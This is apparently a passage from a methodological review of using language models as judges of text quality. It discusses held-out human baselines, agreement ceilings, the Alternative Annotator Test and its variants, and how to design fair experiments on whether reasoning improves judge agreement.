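Many studies correlate a judge's scores with the average of several people's scores, then compare the result with the correlation between two individuals. This gives the judge an easier target, because averaging reduces the noise in individual ratings. On task quality, the judges' correlation rises from 0.418 to 0.519 when the target is the average of all three raters, which seems to put them above the human level of 0.474. The formula for averaging predicts exactly this rise, so it reflects the less noisy target and no change in the judges.

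Mukherjee and colleagues therefore hold out one rater and compare both that rater and the judge with the average of the other two. They report the results as angles between sets of scores. The next table shows the cosine of each angle, which is a correlation. Its last column is calculated from the agreement between raters.

| Rubric | One judge | Average of five judges | Held-out person | Perfect judge |
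|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.73 |

On task quality, averaging the scores of just two judges was enough to do better than the held-out person. On the other two rubrics, even the average of all five judges did worse than that person, because averaging doesn't remove errors that the judges share.

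Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that no panel of such judges, however large, would reach the human level on those two rubrics. That conclusion is stronger than their data support, because it assumes that the benefit of each added judge shrinks by a constant factor. Under the usual formula for averaging, the benefit shrinks more slowly, and an unlimited panel would get roughly 0.42 to 0.46 on linguistic acceptability and a little under 0.5 on hallucinations, about level with one person. The panel would still be far below a perfect judge, so the point about shared errors holds.

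On a second benchmark, about community health, the judges' correlation with human ratings averaged only 0.09, compared with 0.18 between judges. The human ratings came from 15 annotators, but the data doesn't show who gave which rating, so it's impossible to tell how much of the low correlation with human ratings comes from disagreement among the annotators.

### Twenty-two human-rights cases

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 wrote legal assessments based on the facts of European Court of Human Rights cases, using three different prompts. Three senior law students rated how comprehensively each assessment handled the four steps of the court's test for limits on free expression. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, all set to high reasoning effort, rated the same assessments on the same criterion.

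The judges agreed with one another much more than the students did (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 for the judges and 0.09 for the students). But the judges' rank correlations with the students' average were only 0.16 for Claude, 0.24 for DeepSeek and 0.33 for GPT-5.5. On conciseness, the judges hardly agreed even with one another (0.08).

Raina and colleagues describe the judges as reliable but not valid. However, the judges were reliable only on comprehensiveness, and their validity has to be assessed against the highest correlation that the students' disagreement allows. If the students' alpha of 0.09 roughly estimates the reliability of one student, the average of three students has a reliability of 0.23, and even a perfect judge would correlate with that average at only about 0.48. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is about 70% of that. Alpha is low here partly because almost all ratings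 were near the top of the scale. The students were within one point of each other 87% of the time.

The sample is also tiny, with human ratings for 60 assessments of 22 cases. Even if the assessments were independent, the 95% interval around 0.33 would run from about 0.08 to 0.54, so the study can't rank the three judges. Although the judges were poor at predicting the students' scores for individual assessments, their average scores put the three prompts in the same order as the students' did, with almost the same gap between the best and worst prompts (0.52 points against 0.50).

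### Comparing the judge with a person at each level of agreement

An overall figure combines texts that people agree on with texts that they dispute. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) groups the items in three sets of software engineering ratings by how closely the raters agreed. Within each group, it compares the judge with the median rating, and each rater with the median of the other raters.

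One set has 400 commit messages, which are short notes describing a change to a program. Six people rated from 0 to 4 how well each message explained the reason for the change. GPT-4 was the judge, with worked examples and a chain of thought. These are values of Krippendorff's alpha:

| Spread of the six ratings | Messages | Among raters | Held-out person | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 400 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
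| None | 85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| One point | 115 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Two points or more | 200 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

GPT-4 looks better than people overall, and far better on disputed messages, when it is compared with the agreement among raters. When it is compared with a held-out person instead, the overall lead disappears and the lead on disputed messages shrinks to 0.06, which isn't significant. Relative to people, GPT-4 did worst on the messages where all six raters agreed.

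Even the matched comparison can favour the judge on disputed texts. Suppose most people would give a summary a 4, but one rater gives it a 2 and another a 5. Those ratings make the summary count as disputed, and anyone outside the panel who gives it a 4 will look better than the panel. He and colleagues found that, on disputed summaries of code, GPT-4-turbo led the matched human baseline by 0.43 on how adequately a summary covered the code. When they put a person in the judge's place, the person led by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, so such a lead doesn't show that a model judges better than people do.

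Newer models didn't consistently help. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each beat the original judge in at most four of nine comparisons. On the reasons in commit messages, they scored between 0.60 and 0.64, below GPT-4's 0.75.

When a study needs one number, He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement:

$$\text{HCA} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(D_i^{\text{random}} - D_i)}{\sum_i w_i\,(D_i^{\text{random}} - C_i)}$$

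For item $i$, $D_i$ is the judge's average distance from the human ratings, $C_i$ is the average distance between raters, and $D_i^{\text{random}}$ is the expected distance for a random scorer. The item's weight $w_i$ is $D_i^{\text{random}} - C_i$, or zero if that difference is negative, so heavily disputed items don't count. On this measure, a random scorer gets 0 and a typical rater gets 1.

The name is a little misleading because the measure can exceed 1. If three people give 4, 4 and 3 on a five-point scale where all scores are equally common, a judge that gives a 4 gets 1.5 on that item. This is because the judge matches the majority and is compared with the average rater, which includes the person who gave a 3.

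CodeVisionary adds reasoning by having several agents write their reasons and scores, then negotiate a joint score. With GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, it did better on this measure than the same model judging alone on six of nine criteria. Only the two gains on conciseness were clear, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. The result rose from −0.32 to 0.05 for Java and from 0.12 to 0.49 for Python. CodeVisionary did worse on fluency in both languages.

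### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

The Alternative Annotator Test turns the idea of a held-out person into a yes-or-no decision. It needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 texts, and works as follows:

1. Leave out one person. For each text, check whether the judge or that person is closer to the remaining raters. Suppose the remaining raters gave 4 and 5, the judge gave 4 and the person left out gave 3. The judge's typical error is 0.71 points and the person's is 1.58, so the judge wins. A tie counts for both.
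2. Calculate how often the judge does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the judge.
3. Test whether the judge's rate is significantly higher than the person's rate minus an allowance for the cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues use an allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
4. Repeat this for every person and correct for the number of tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

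With plain prompts, none of six models from 2024 passed on SummEval or MT-Bench. In a smaller experiment with four of the models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o-mini passed on SummEval when the prompt included four rated examples. Chain of thought lowered performance in 45% of cases. It raised GPT-4o's correlation on SummEval from 0.52 to 0.58, but GPT-4o still beat almost none of the experts.

The test measures how close a judge's scores are to people's, so a judge can do well without ranking summaries correctly. On SummEval, Mistral 7B's scores had a correlation of 0.12 with people's, yet it did at least as well as a randomly chosen expert on 62% of items. GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.54 but did as well on only 48%. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to unbalanced labels. When most ratings are the same, a judge that usually gives the common score will be close to people even if it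 can't tell good summaries from bad ones. A study should therefore also report a correlation.

The original test also requires knowing who gave each rating and having the same people rate enough of the texts. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes these requirements. It repeatedly draws three human ratings per text, replaces one with the judge's score, and measures agreement before and after. By default, a judge passes only if disagreement grows by at most 10%. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, the pass rate was 37.3% with a plain prompt and 35.3% with chain of thought. Taking the majority across three prompts (plain, with examples, and with chain of thought) raised it to 41.3%. Changing the reasoning effort had mixed effects across datasets.

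This test is meaningless when people agree very little, because a judge that scores at random can pass it when human agreement is below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend agreement of at least 0.2, which the comprehensiveness ratings in the human-rights study wouldn't meet.

### A fair test of whether reasoning helps

A fair experiment compares the same model with its reasoning switched on and off. It should use the same criterion, scale, texts and method of turning the output into a score in both conditions. Averaging 20 runs in one condition but using a single run in the other would change $R_j$ in the attenuation formula, and the benefit of averaging could look like a benefit of reasoning.

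Since detailed criteria can remove the benefit of reasoning, the experiment should test both a short and a detailed rubric, each with reasoning on and off. A fifth condition could turn reasoning off and use the same amount of computation to produce repeated scores. Without this condition, a gain from reasoning would show only that extra computation helped.

Disagreement among people sets the same upper limit on measured agreement for a judge with and without extra reasoning, if both versions score the same texts and are compared with the same ratings. This makes a real gain look smaller, but it doesn't favour either version. A study might find no benefit on disputed texts just because the ratings there are too noisy to show one, so it should report results by level of human agreement.

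A report of such an experiment should include the agreement between raters on each criterion, the matched score of a held-out person, the cost, and the number of missing scores. If people agree at 0.45 and a judge's agreement with a single rater rises from 0.40 to 0.42, readers can then see that the ceiling is about 0.67 and that most of the gap remains. Publishing every individual rating would let other researchers repeat these checks.

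The statistical test should apply to the difference between the two versions. A simple method is to resample whole articles, with all their summaries, thousands of times and recalculate the difference each time. Researchers also need to test several wordings of the prompt, since Chiang and Lee's results suggest that wording alone can move a correlation by 0.04. If they choose the best wording, they should confirm the result on new texts.

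The researchers should also decide beforehand how large a gain in agreement would justify the cost of reasoning. Suppose reasoning triples the price and they want a gain of at least 0.03 in return. If the measured gain is 0.01 with an interval from −0.03 to 0.05, the true gain may or may not be large enough. An interval from 0.00 to 0.02 is a good reason to leave reasoning off, because all of it is below 0.03.
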